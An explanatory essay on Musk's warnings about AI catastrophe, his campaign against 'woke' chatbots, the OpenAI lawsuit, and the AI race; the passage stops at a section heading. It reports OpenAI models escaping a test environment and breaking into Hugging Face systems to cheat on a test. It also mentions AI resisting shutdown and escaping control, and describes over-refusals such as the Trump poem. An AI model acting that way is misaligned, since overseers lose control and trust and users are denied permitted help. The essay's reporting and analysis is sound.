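# Elon Musk's warnings about AI catastrophe and his campaign against "woke AI"

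## What do "AI safety" and "woke AI" mean in American politics?

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has warned since 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and in 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that aimed to prevent AI disasters. Since late 2022 he has also attacked rival companies' chatbots as "woke". In 2023 he founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, to build a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative, the chatbot Grok. Many people on the American right regard AI safety as a cover for censorship, so they would expect an opponent of woke chatbots to oppose AI safety too.

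Whether the positions really conflict depends a good deal on what the words mean, and American politicians, executives and journalists use them loosely.

### Three meanings of "safety"

The oldest meaning of "AI safety" is preventing AI from causing a catastrophe such as mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers who call their field "AI safety" usually mean this. They worry that a model could guide a terrorist through making a pathogen, and that a future system could pursue its own aims and resist attempts to switch it off.

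Companies also speak of safety when they limit a chatbot's output of hate speech, threats, sexual material involving children, and false claims about elections. Social media firms call the same work "trust and safety" or content moderation.

Bias reduction is the effort to keep an AI system from treating some groups of people worse than others. In December 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", complained about Colorado's law on this. Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* quotes him as saying that the state had outlawed any model that creates a "disparate impact" on a protected group, meaning a worse result for that group whatever the developer intended.

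Critics use "woke AI" to describe a system that they think favours progressive opinions or suppresses conservative ones. Taken literally, the complaint is about content limits and bias reduction, not pathogens or runaway machines. But AI companies use much the same tool for all three kinds of safety.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

*How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word of a sentence, using text from a large part of the internet. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, along with the biases of the people who wrote the text. It develops a particular tendency to help or to decline requests only in fine-tuning, when further training on a much smaller set of examples shapes how it answers.

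Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that OpenAI used shortly before ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. This took about 13,000 requests.
2. The model produced several answers to the same request and the contractors ranked them. With rankings for about 33,000 requests, the researchers trained a separate "reward model", which takes any answer and returns one number, a prediction of how well the contractors would like it.
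3. The main model answered another 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the main model so that its scores went up.

Ouyang and colleagues let these early models comply with harmful requests, but they pointed out that the same technique could make a model refuse. Suppose the model gives two answers to a question about growing a lethal virus, one describing the procedure and the other politely refusing. The company's guidelines tell contractors to rank the refusal higher. After enough such examples, the reward model gives refusals high scores, and the main model, adjusted to earn high scores, refuses. Nobody has to write a rule for every dangerous question, because the model generalises from the examples to requests that no contractor saw.

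The procedure is the same whatever the contractors' reasons for preferring one answer. Its three steps would work the same way for an ethnic joke or a question about abortion as for the virus. OpenAI's examples of guidance to its reviewers include "do not complete requests for illegal content" and "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has used AI feedback in place of human ratings for part of this work. A single sentence in its list of principles, reproduced in *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, bars both "toxic, racist, or sexist" answers and answers that encourage illegal or violent behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be "harmless", by which they meant that the models should not cause physical, psychological or social harm.

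Conservatives often ask whose values a chatbot has learned. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the 2022 models learned the values of the contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, rather than human values in general. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Training can also make a model lean right. In *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2023) describes fine-tuning a close relative of ChatGPT on a few hundred right-leaning answers, partly inspired by writers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman. The computing cost less than $300. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, gave consistently right-of-centre answers on political tests that he had kept out of the training.

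### The virus and the joke

A chatbot might refuse to explain how to grow and spread a lethal virus. It might also tell a user a joke about men, then refuse to tell the same joke about women and give a short lecture instead.

Refusing the virus request protects conservatives and progressives equally, whatever the politics of the person asking. In the joke case no lives are at stake, and people object because changing one word changes the answer. A company could defend this uneven treatment by arguing that some groups have suffered more from abuse than others, but that is a political judgement many Americans reject.

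There was evidence of unevenness early on. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates, which gave him 6,764 insults for each group he tested, and in January 2023 he ran them through the automated filter that OpenAI offered for detecting hateful text. The filter flagged insults to women more readily than identical insults to men, and insults to liberals more readily than insults to conservatives. The gaps were of moderate size. Whether the target was men or women accounted for about 8% of the variation in scores, and the party label for about 2%. But the political gap is awkward for the defence from past suffering, since, as Rozado remarks, few people think of Democrats as a disadvantaged group. He also put ChatGPT itself through 15 political quizzes, of which 14 placed it on the left and one in the middle. (Quizzes of this kind demand an opinion on every question,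 so they may exaggerate what an ordinary user would meet.)

Most conservatives first encountered "woke AI" through screenshots of chatbot answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and according to *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), the charge that it was woke began to circulate after an article in *National Review*, a conservative magazine. Fox News reported that Nate Hochman, one of the magazine's writers, had asked for a story in which Donald Trump beat Joe Biden and received a banner reading "False Election Narrative Prohibited". A *Daily Wire* writer got a story in which Biden won a debate against Trump, but not one in which Trump won. Senator Ted Cruz took up the complaint, and the *Washington Examiner* reported that Chaya Raichik, who runs the Libs of TikTok account, found that the chatbot would praise a former CNN host but not the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro.

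In the best-known case, ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Trump's good qualities but wrote one about Biden's. A tweet showing both responses drew 29 million views and a worried reply from Musk. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reproduced the difference in mid-April 2023, but when it repeated the test in early May, ChatGPT was willing to write about Trump.

People disagreed about the cause. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The College Fix for *ChatGPT refuses to write poem admiring Trump, produces poem praising Biden* that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained it to hew to left-wing ideology". Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* points to an accident. Sources inside OpenAI denied that the company had ever made a rule about Trump, and OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by the refusals. One possible explanation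 is that raters had marked down inflammatory answers and, because much online text about Trump is inflammatory, the model had learned to avoid him too. This fits the known tendency of fine-tuning to overshoot, and OpenAI conceded publicly that ChatGPT sometimes refused things it shouldn't. The raters or their instructions could also have been politically biased. Rozado listed the raters, their instructions and the training text as possible causes, but could not say which mattered most.

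The cause may matter less politically than what users could check. Anyone can test a chatbot's rule about jokes by swapping "men" for "women" in a request, but few people can test whether a refusal about viruses is necessary or drawn in the right place, because that takes expertise and the dangerous answer itself. So people judge the refusals they can't check by the ones they can. The Washington Times (2023) described a viral example that involved both offensive speech and catastrophe, in which ChatGPT would not utter a racial slur even to save the world from nuclear devastation. To its critics, "safety" training had produced a chatbot that put avoiding offense above preventing mass death.

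This is a poor argument against preventing catastrophe, since a company's silly policy on jokes does not make a virus any less lethal. But it does give some reason to distrust the people who set the limits. If a company's staff did not notice their own bias on an easy question, an outsider may fairly want someone else to check how they handle hard ones.

### Safety and censorship as one project

Some critics go much further and treat AI safety, content moderation and the effective altruism movement as a single political project. In this view, referred to here as the conflation, the same people do all of this work, use the same methods, and share the aim of controlling what everyone else may say and build.

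Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good it can with a given amount of money or time. Some of its members concluded that preventing human extinction was an unusually good use of both, and EA donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety. One prominent donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was later convicted of fraud. His fall did lasting damage to the movement's reputation. In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reported that he was relying on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who had documented hundreds of groups calling for strict AI rules and traced much of their money to a few EA donors, including Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2026 the White House devoted a memo to the movement. The funding links EA to AI safety,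 but equating AI safety with "woke AI" also requires a link to rules about jokes, which the funding doesn't provide.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the fullest case for the link in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published on the firm's website, a16z, in June 2023. He grants that no platform can allow everything, and that nearly every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence. But he writes that once a framework for restricting even terrible content exists, officials and activists will press to widen it, and he says he watched this happen to social media for a decade. In his view, the same demands about hate speech and misinformation have now moved to AI under the name of "alignment", with support from the same narrow coastal elite. He thinks the stakes are higher this time because AI will probably become "the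 control layer for everything in the world".

This version of the argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. Sincere people could build systems that make AI refuse requests, in order to prevent mass murder, and others could take those systems over. The argument is still a prediction, and Fortune (2023) noted that Andreessen gave no specific example of excessive censorship in AI. His use of "alignment" is also peculiar. Researchers use the word to mean making a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, which covers both a chatbot that follows instructions and a future machine that doesn't turn on its makers.

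Of the three parts, "same methods" holds up best, and the evidence for it is stronger than critics tend to realise. Ouyang and colleagues belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, and they presented their technique as a building block for controlling superhuman systems. Research concerned with future catastrophe therefore supplied the tool that later produced the Trump poem. But much of the work on preventing catastrophe has nothing to do with how chatbots talk to users. For example, SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols.

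"Same people" is shakier. Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that AI companies were "born woke" and, as MRC Free Speech America (2024) summarised him, that many social media censors had moved over to AI. Sacks has attacked Anthropic for hiring from what he calls the "Biden AI team", MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported. Some movement of staff between such jobs is only to be expected. But Andreessen himself has described two camps that do not get on. On The Jordan Harbinger Show he spoke of a "schism", in which people who wanted speech controls "hijacked" a movement that had worried about machines killing everyone. If so, the people who fear extinction are the victims of the takeover, and it is odd to hold them responsible for it. (Andreessen has no patience with them either. He calls their fear a category error and their movement a cult.)

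The claim about a shared aim of control is the hardest to test because it concerns motives. Sacks made it most bluntly in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* explains that he was referring partly to the company's support for SB 53. He was thus treating a law about publishing safety protocols as a way to promote progressive chatbots. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that several studies had found no unusual political bias in its models.

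By August 2026 Sacks had a better version of the argument. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic's leader thinks the most advanced AI is "too powerful to distribute; we believe it is too powerful to centralize". This is a serious objection to licensing or testing regimes, but it would apply even if every chatbot were perfectly neutral, so it doesn't support the idea that safety and wokeness are the same thing. Sacks's other charge, that Anthropic stokes fear so that regulation will burden its smaller competitors, doesn't support it either, because a company could do that without being woke.

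### Universal, or inevitable?

Andreessen and Sacks conflate AI safety with "woke AI," but the American right as a whole does not appear to. Musk, for example, seems to be a prominent conservative who both fears AI catastrophe and dislikes woke chatbots.

It is a different claim that the right was bound to end up here, given that one word and one training method served such different purposes. Musk's example can do much less to settle that, since an exception doesn't show what most people would have thought had companies behaved differently. The disappearance of the Trump poem refusal within about three months suggests that at least some of the provocation was avoidable. Against that, people who fear extinction did try to break away from the speech debate by renaming their cause "AI notkilleveryoneism", and the name never caught on widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning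 about that danger, was asked in April 2023 about the difficulty of moderating chatbots. "Politics as it exists today doesn't draw lines that finely," he told Zahn (2023), in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT.'*

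## What has Musk said about the danger of AI?

Musk's fear of AI predates his quarrel with "woke" chatbots by about eight years. In August 2014 he tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October, at an aerospace symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he gave a warning that still appears in headlines, such as Afifi-Sabet's *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (2026). He compared the situation to horror stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong. Musk added that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps at the international level.

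In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on catastrophic risks from technology, for research on keeping AI beneficial. That December, little more than a year after the demon speech, he helped found OpenAI, a nonprofit that would build advanced AI, on the theory that if someone was going to build it, a charity should be among the builders. He later told a court that he did so because Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" and needed a "counterpoint", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. *Elon Musk testifies in a case that could change the path*, by Delouya and Gold, reports that he puts his donations to OpenAI at $44 million or more.

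In July 2017, Musk told a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and one of the rare cases in which regulators should act before harm occurs. Most of the governors' questions were about electric cars and jobs, and no state passed a law on catastrophic AI risk as a result.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 after a struggle over who would control the organisation. In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Musk's name was one of the first on the letter, according to Fortune (2024), but no laboratory stopped training such systems.

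### Ten to twenty per cent

Musk was once much more pessimistic about AI. In November 2017 *Rolling Stone* reported that he had told staff at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that efforts to make AI safe had "maybe a five to 10 percent chance of success". Since 2024 he has put the chance of disaster at about 10% to 20%. In March 2024 he said at a technology conference that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field, that there was about a 10% or 20% chance that AI would end humanity. That October he told investors in Riyadh that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him in a televised interview how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. Reilly quoted his answer in *The Spectator* as "20 per cent likely, maybe 10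 per cent" within five to ten years.

Musk's figures from 2024 and 2025 are less consistent than they look because they don't all measure the same thing. "Goes bad" could include many outcomes short of extinction, and the Riyadh estimate had no deadline. His answer to Cruz specified both the worst outcome and a date. Taken literally, it is a much more alarming claim, though he may have been repeating a familiar figure in response to a new question. He didn't say how he arrived at the figure, and it is best read as a rough statement that the danger is serious but survival is more likely than not.

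Musk's upper figure of 20% is not unusual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists it alongside Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction and a 25% chance from Anthropic's Dario Amodei that things go "really, really badly".

Musk's mood was already changing while his estimate of the risk stayed the same. When he launched a new version of Grok in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it turned out badly (Fortune, 2025).

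### On the witness stand

Musk made his longest public statement about the danger under oath, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He accused them of turning a charity into a business, and the case reached a federal jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. He wanted OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, Altman and Brockman removed from its board, and about $130 billion paid to its charitable foundation.

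On 28 April Musk told the jury that AI could make everyone prosperous but "could also kill us all", and that he had held "extreme concerns" about it for a very long time. He said humanity should want the future of *Star Trek*, not *The Terminator* (the full comparison is in the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony*). According to SFist (2026), he returned to the theme so often that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, scolded him.

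Two days later the judge told Musk's lawyers that their client, "despite these risks", was building a company "in the exact same space". She said many people did not want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands either. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* that she then told both sides to keep the dangers of AI out of the trial, since the case was about promises made to a charity. The subject kept coming up anyway. SecurityWeek reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, testified that the first company to build an AI surpassing humans at many tasks would gain a very large and growing lead over everyone else. Each side accused the other's leader of wanting that power for himself.

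Musk fared poorly under cross-examination about the connection between profit and safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked what he knew about the company's safety procedures, Musk replied that because OpenAI sought a profit, it could not be safe. He seemed not to recognise the term "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a company describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Savitt then had him confirm that Tesla, SpaceX, Neuralink and the social network X were all for-profit, and Musk called them all "socially beneficial".

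Musk can't easily hold both views, because if seeking profit makes an AI company unsafe, then xAI is unsafe too. OpenAI also said that Musk had once pushed for a for-profit structure that he would fully control. His narrower complaint avoids the contradiction. He accepted that anyone may start a business, but objected to taking a charity's money and turning the charity into one. "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it," he told Savitt. That complaint may be valid, but it concerns donors' rights and has little to do with whether AI will kill people.

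The jury settled neither point. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed his claims, saying that substantial evidence supported the finding, DW reported. Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He was right that nobody had ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. The jurors also never reached OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival AI business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains.

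### "Let's enjoy the ride"

Two months after the verdict, Musk sounded more optimistic. In an interview published on 23 July 2026, he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that the likeliest result was "an age of amazing abundance". When she asked whether he had changed his earlier estimate of the risk, 10% to 20%, he said it was "not zero" but that he had come to the "philosophical conclusion to look on the bright side". She summed this up as hoping for the best and going along for the ride, and he agreed, saying, "Let's enjoy the ride is my philosophy at this point."

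According to a summary attached to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk still holds to the 10% to 20% estimate, but in the exchange the number comes from Minton Beddoes. When she asked whether he stood by it, he talked about the heat death of the universe and argued that if everything ends that way, life must be about the journey. She pointed out that ten years is much sooner than the heat death of the universe.

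Asked whether humans would still be in control in ten years, Musk thought it unlikely, which matters more than the missing percentage. He compared humanity's position to that of chimpanzees faced with a far more intelligent species. Since a permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, Musk now expects a catastrophe and is cheerful about it. His 10% to 20% was closer to the chance that the machines would treat humans badly after humans lost control, not the chance of losing control itself.

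He explained the new attitude by saying that nobody, himself included, could stop AI's momentum, and that people would probably be wrong to stop it even if they could, since he expected AI to make everyone enormously rich.

The second reason is much bolder, and it is hard to reconcile with his own numbers. If the chance of extinction is 10% to 20%, then a good outcome was already the most likely one in 2024, when he still sounded alarmed. The case for a pause depends on how the harm from waiting compares with the harm it might prevent. Extinction would rule out the abundance that a pause would only delay. The letter Musk signed in 2023 asked for a pause of only six months. To refuse even that, one would have to believe that a pause couldn't make AI any safer or that the delay itself would do great harm (people do die of diseases that a better AI might cure), and Musk argued for neither.

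Minton Beddoes compared the danger to a rocket flight, asking Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he replied. Unlike a passenger, however, Musk is one of a handful of people building AI, and everyone else on Earth is exposed to the risk without having agreed to it.

Musk is not entirely fatalistic about AI, and in the same interview he proposed ways to reduce the danger. He wanted the leading laboratories to talk every few weeks about safety and to give one another a week or two to inspect new models before release. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He wanted Chinese laboratories included and was prepared to talk to Altman if necessary. He also told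 his interviewers that AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

Musk recorded the interview on a Monday. The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) presents the breach as a reason to doubt his calm. That Wednesday, Musk posted "We are in the Singularity", referring to a hypothetical moment when AI begins to advance too quickly for humans to predict or control.

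His public tone did not settle after that. In mid-September he backed a call from Amodei to slow AI development, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. On 29 September, standing beside President Trump outside the West Wing, he was back to promising an "age of abundance". People would receive a "universal high income", and robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets himself. "Not if they haven't got a job," a reporter called out. Musk's reply, in Stanciuc's account, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (2026), was that jobs have always changed. ("SI", for "super intelligence", was the name for AI that Trump had adopted as policy that day.)

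### Do the warnings serve his business?

OpenAI's lawyers told the jury Musk would do anything to attack a competitor, and many of his critics believe his talk of extinction is part of that attack. A company that is behind would benefit from persuading the leading company to stop.

Commercial interest does not explain the origin of Musk's fear of AI, since he compared AI to a demon nine years before he had a chatbot to sell. In those years he gave tens of millions of dollars to nonprofits and asked governors to regulate AI, even though Tesla's self-driving plans depended on the technology. In 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, which would have applied to xAI too.

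The charge is a strong one against the pause letter. In counterclaims to his lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of having "quietly created" xAI in March 2023 and then, days later, backing a moratorium "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up" (quoted in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI counter-sues Elon Musk for attempts to 'take down' AI rival*). According to the trial log in techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, he instead signed the letter shortly before he set up the company. The Nevada registration supports OpenAI's order of events, since it dates X.AI Corp. to 9 March and the letter came out on 22 March.

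The letter's terms would have greatly helped a new company like Musk's. It asked companies not to go beyond GPT-4 for six months, and his company, then two weeks old, was nowhere near that level. The company could have hired staff and bought chips while OpenAI paused. Savitt asked Musk why he had not disclosed the company when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatories.

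The other signatures do help Musk. Russell signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, and neither had a rival company to protect. Musk hadn't written the letter, and the case for a pause didn't depend on his motives. But this is a weak answer to Savitt's question. The letter got much of its publicity from Musk's name, and readers who took him for a worried outsider would have wanted to know that he had just registered a competitor.

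His warnings since then are harder to read as salesmanship. When he gave the Riyadh audience his estimate of 10% to 20%, he was raising billions of dollars for xAI, and companies don't usually tell investors that their technology might kill them. A cynic could reply that the warning also advertises a very powerful product. Axios noted that Anthropic faced the same suspicion in September 2026, when one of its researchers spoke publicly about doom weeks before the company was due to sell shares.

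Musk's advice about AI reflects his business interests more plainly than his warnings do. He wanted oversight when he had no AI laboratory, and he signed a call for a pause when he had a new one with nothing to lose by a delay. After putting many billions into AI, he doubted that anyone should press a stop button. *The Economist* remarked that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". None of this proves he is insincere, since people often come to believe what suits them, but it makes his recommendations weak evidence about what would make AI safer. In September 2026 he backed a slowdown, which doesn't fit the pattern, although his company had fallen behind again by then.

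### "Build it first"

Musk told *The Economist* that he had long declined to take part in AI, except to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Anthropic then split off from OpenAI and, in his view, took the lead. He said these actions had sped up AI, "which wasn't really my intention". Since everything seemed to lead to acceleration, he said, a person could be sad about it or "join the club".

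A few weeks later he reportedly went further. SpaceX had just completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, and in August Musk addressed its staff for the first time. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a report on the meeting by the news site The Information, based on five unnamed insiders. He told them that Grok had fallen behind its rivals and that he wasn't used to losing. He also said that AI models were sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did.

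In 2014 Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon. He warned against it, saying that the man in such stories foolishly believes he can control the demon. Twelve years later Musk still thinks that nobody can control AI, but he now concludes that his company should build it.

Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, thinks that this makes no sense at all: if AI will inevitably escape human control, why does it matter who builds it? The objection works against the argument as reported, but a few anonymous listeners' version of a speech may have lost a step. A plausible missing step is that a builder who can't control an AI for ever might still shape what it wants before it gets loose. Parents can't control their adult children either, and they still care who brings them up. With that step added, the argument runs as follows:

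1. Somebody will build AI that humans can't control, whatever Musk does.
2. Whoever builds it first will have the most influence over what it values.
3. Musk's company would give it better values than its rivals would.
4. So Musk's company should try to build it first.

This is coherent, but it depends on the company having a fair chance of winning, and Musk had just told the staff that it was losing. In March 2026 he had written that xAI "was not built right first time around". A laboratory in third or fourth place has little influence over the goals of the first uncontrollable AI, but it certainly gives the leaders another reason to hurry.

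The deeper problem is that Altman, Amodei, the head of a Chinese laboratory or any other competitor could put their own name in the third line. Suppose that five companies each believe there is a 10% chance of disaster if they build the technology first and a 20% chance if a rival does. Each has a good reason to race. But if racing leaves less time for testing, and so doubles the danger whoever wins, even the winner ends up with the 20% risk it was racing to avoid, and at most one of the five can have been right about being the safest. The first line of the argument, that AI is unstoppable, is true in large part because each company that might stop has concluded that the others won't, and so keeps going.

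Musk co-founded OpenAI because he didn't trust Google to build AI safely. The people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic had similar doubts about OpenAI, and Musk started xAI because he trusted none of these companies. By his own account, the result so far has been faster AI development and more companies racing to build it.

The best defence of Musk's decision to join the AI race is that staying out would not have ended it. If other companies were going ahead anyway, his abstaining might only have left the choice of values to people he distrusts. But this defence still depends on his claim that his AI would be better than theirs. He bases that claim on his view that Grok will be curious and seek the truth, while rival companies are teaching their AI to lie.

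## How did Musk come to campaign against "woke AI"?

Musk was calling "wokeness" a threat to civilisation before he began complaining about chatbots. The fact-checking site Snopes traced the phrase "woke mind virus" in his posts back to December 2021. In April 2022 he blamed the virus for Netflix's financial troubles, and in May he called Yale University its epicentre. A day later he wrote that unless it was stopped, the virus would destroy civilisation and humanity would never reach Mars. He had talked about AI in much the same terms since 2014, but by mid-2022 he had not yet linked the two threats.

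Musk had backed Joe Biden in 2020, but in May 2022 he announced that he would vote Republican. That October he bought Twitter, later renaming it X, for $44 billion. He complained that the platform had been "drifting in a bad direction", UnHerd (2023) reported. About 80% of the staff left or lost their jobs, and Musk said that many of them had worked on censorship. According to the New Statesman (2026), he remade the platform to amplify his own world-view. In July 2024 he endorsed Donald Trump, and he spent more than $250 million on the election.

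Musk then cut federal jobs for the new administration until he and Trump fell out in June 2025 over a tax and spending bill. They made up that autumn.

Musk's campaign against woke AI began 19 months before he endorsed Trump, so their alliance can't explain it. His experience at Twitter explains more. In December 2022 he was giving journalists internal documents, the "Twitter Files", to show that the company's old management had suppressed stories for political reasons. When ChatGPT appeared and also declined to say certain things, he was ready to explain that as political too.

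### "In other words, lie"

At first Musk admired ChatGPT. Days after its release he told Sam Altman that it was "scary good" and complained that the news media were neglecting it because it was "not a far left cause", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'* (2023). He had turned against it by the end of the year, writing in December that "the danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly".

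In the post, Musk equates wokeness with lying and calls such lying deadly, without arguing for either claim. TIME's *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* disputed the first, arguing that chatbots did state falsehoods with great confidence, but that this was largely separate from companies' efforts to make them less racist and sexist. The examples then in circulation support this. A chatbot that declines to write a poem about Trump may be unfair, but it hasn't said anything false. The following April, Musk gave a wider definition of lying that would include refusals. *National Review* reported his complaint that developers were training AI to comment on some things and not others, and to "not say what the data demands that it say".

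On 17 February 2023 Musk posted "What we need is TruthGPT" (reproduced in gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*). At the end of the month the news site The Information reported that he was recruiting researchers to build a rival to ChatGPT. The next day he posted a meme that *'Woke' vs. 'based'* (Daniel, 2023) describes as showing "Based AI" scaring off "Woke AI". ("Based" began as hip-hop slang for being true to oneself, and right-wing internet users adopted it as praise for voicing controversial opinions.) Igor Babuschkin, one of the researchers Musk had approached, played down the politics, telling The Information that the aim was better reasoning and more factual answers, and that Musk did not want a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

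The day after the meme, Musk told Tesla's investors that AI was "quite a dangerous technology" and that he feared he had helped to speed it up. He said it needed "some kind of, like, regulatory authority", Mollman (2023) reported. He was by now making both complaints in the same week, though he shared the memes with his followers and raised regulation with his shareholders.

### One sitting with Tucker Carlson

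Musk combined his warnings about AI catastrophe with his criticism of "woke AI" in a two-part Fox News interview with Tucker Carlson, then one of the most popular conservative hosts in America. The first part aired on 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the pause letter.

Much of what Musk said was an argument for regulation. Federal agencies oversee food, drugs and aircraft, he argued, and AI is more dangerous than a badly made car or a badly maintained plane because it could destroy civilisation. According to Fox's account, carried by the Observer-Reporter, he wanted to start with a new agency that would collect proposals from the AI industry and draft rules that the leading companies could accept. KTVZ adds that the agency would first try to understand the technology. Musk said he knew from making cars and rockets that being regulated was "not fun". But if governments waited for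 a disaster, he said, the AI might already be in control. He had used his only private meeting with President Obama to ask for AI regulation.

In the same conversation he said that ChatGPT's makers were training it to be politically correct, "which is another way of saying untruthful things", and that training AI to deceive was the path to dystopia (SFist has the fuller quotation). He proposed his own chatbot, TruthGPT, as an answer to both political correctness in AI and the risk of human extinction. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson to discuss dangers* quotes him saying it was perhaps "the best path to safety", because an AI trying to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to wipe out.

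Carlson accepted both warnings, but he saw lying by AI as the worse danger in its own right, whereas Musk argued that it mattered so much because it could lead to catastrophe. Promoting the interview that morning, Carlson compared AI to nuclear weapons and said that Musk wanted to "put the brakes on". But he said the "deeper problem", beyond the risk that AI might enslave everyone, was that it would "control our understanding of reality" and could lie for political effect. He worried about what this would do to elections.

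Conservative outlets took the interview calmly. *National Review* opened with the call for regulation, then reported the charge that OpenAI was training AI to lie, and objected to neither. The Daily Wire's *Elon Musk Warns Of Grave Danger That AI Could Pose To Humanity* led with extinction and regulation, though in February the outlet had covered his recruiting as a new effort against woke AI. The Washington Times led with ChatGPT's liberal bias. These were news stories about a man many of their readers admired, so they are poor evidence that conservatives wanted an AI regulator. But they do suggest that in April 2023 a conservative could ask for one on Fox News without being suspected of plotting to censor. Two months later, Marc Andreessen published his essay tying AI safety to speech control.

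Musk's campaign against "woke AI" tended to discredit his warnings about catastrophe. SFist, a San Francisco news site, joked that he wanted an AI "that will be allowed to be racist, or something" and asked whether he was confusing his culture war with the AI race. It conceded that many people in the field also wanted regulation.

### A safety adviser for a dollar a year

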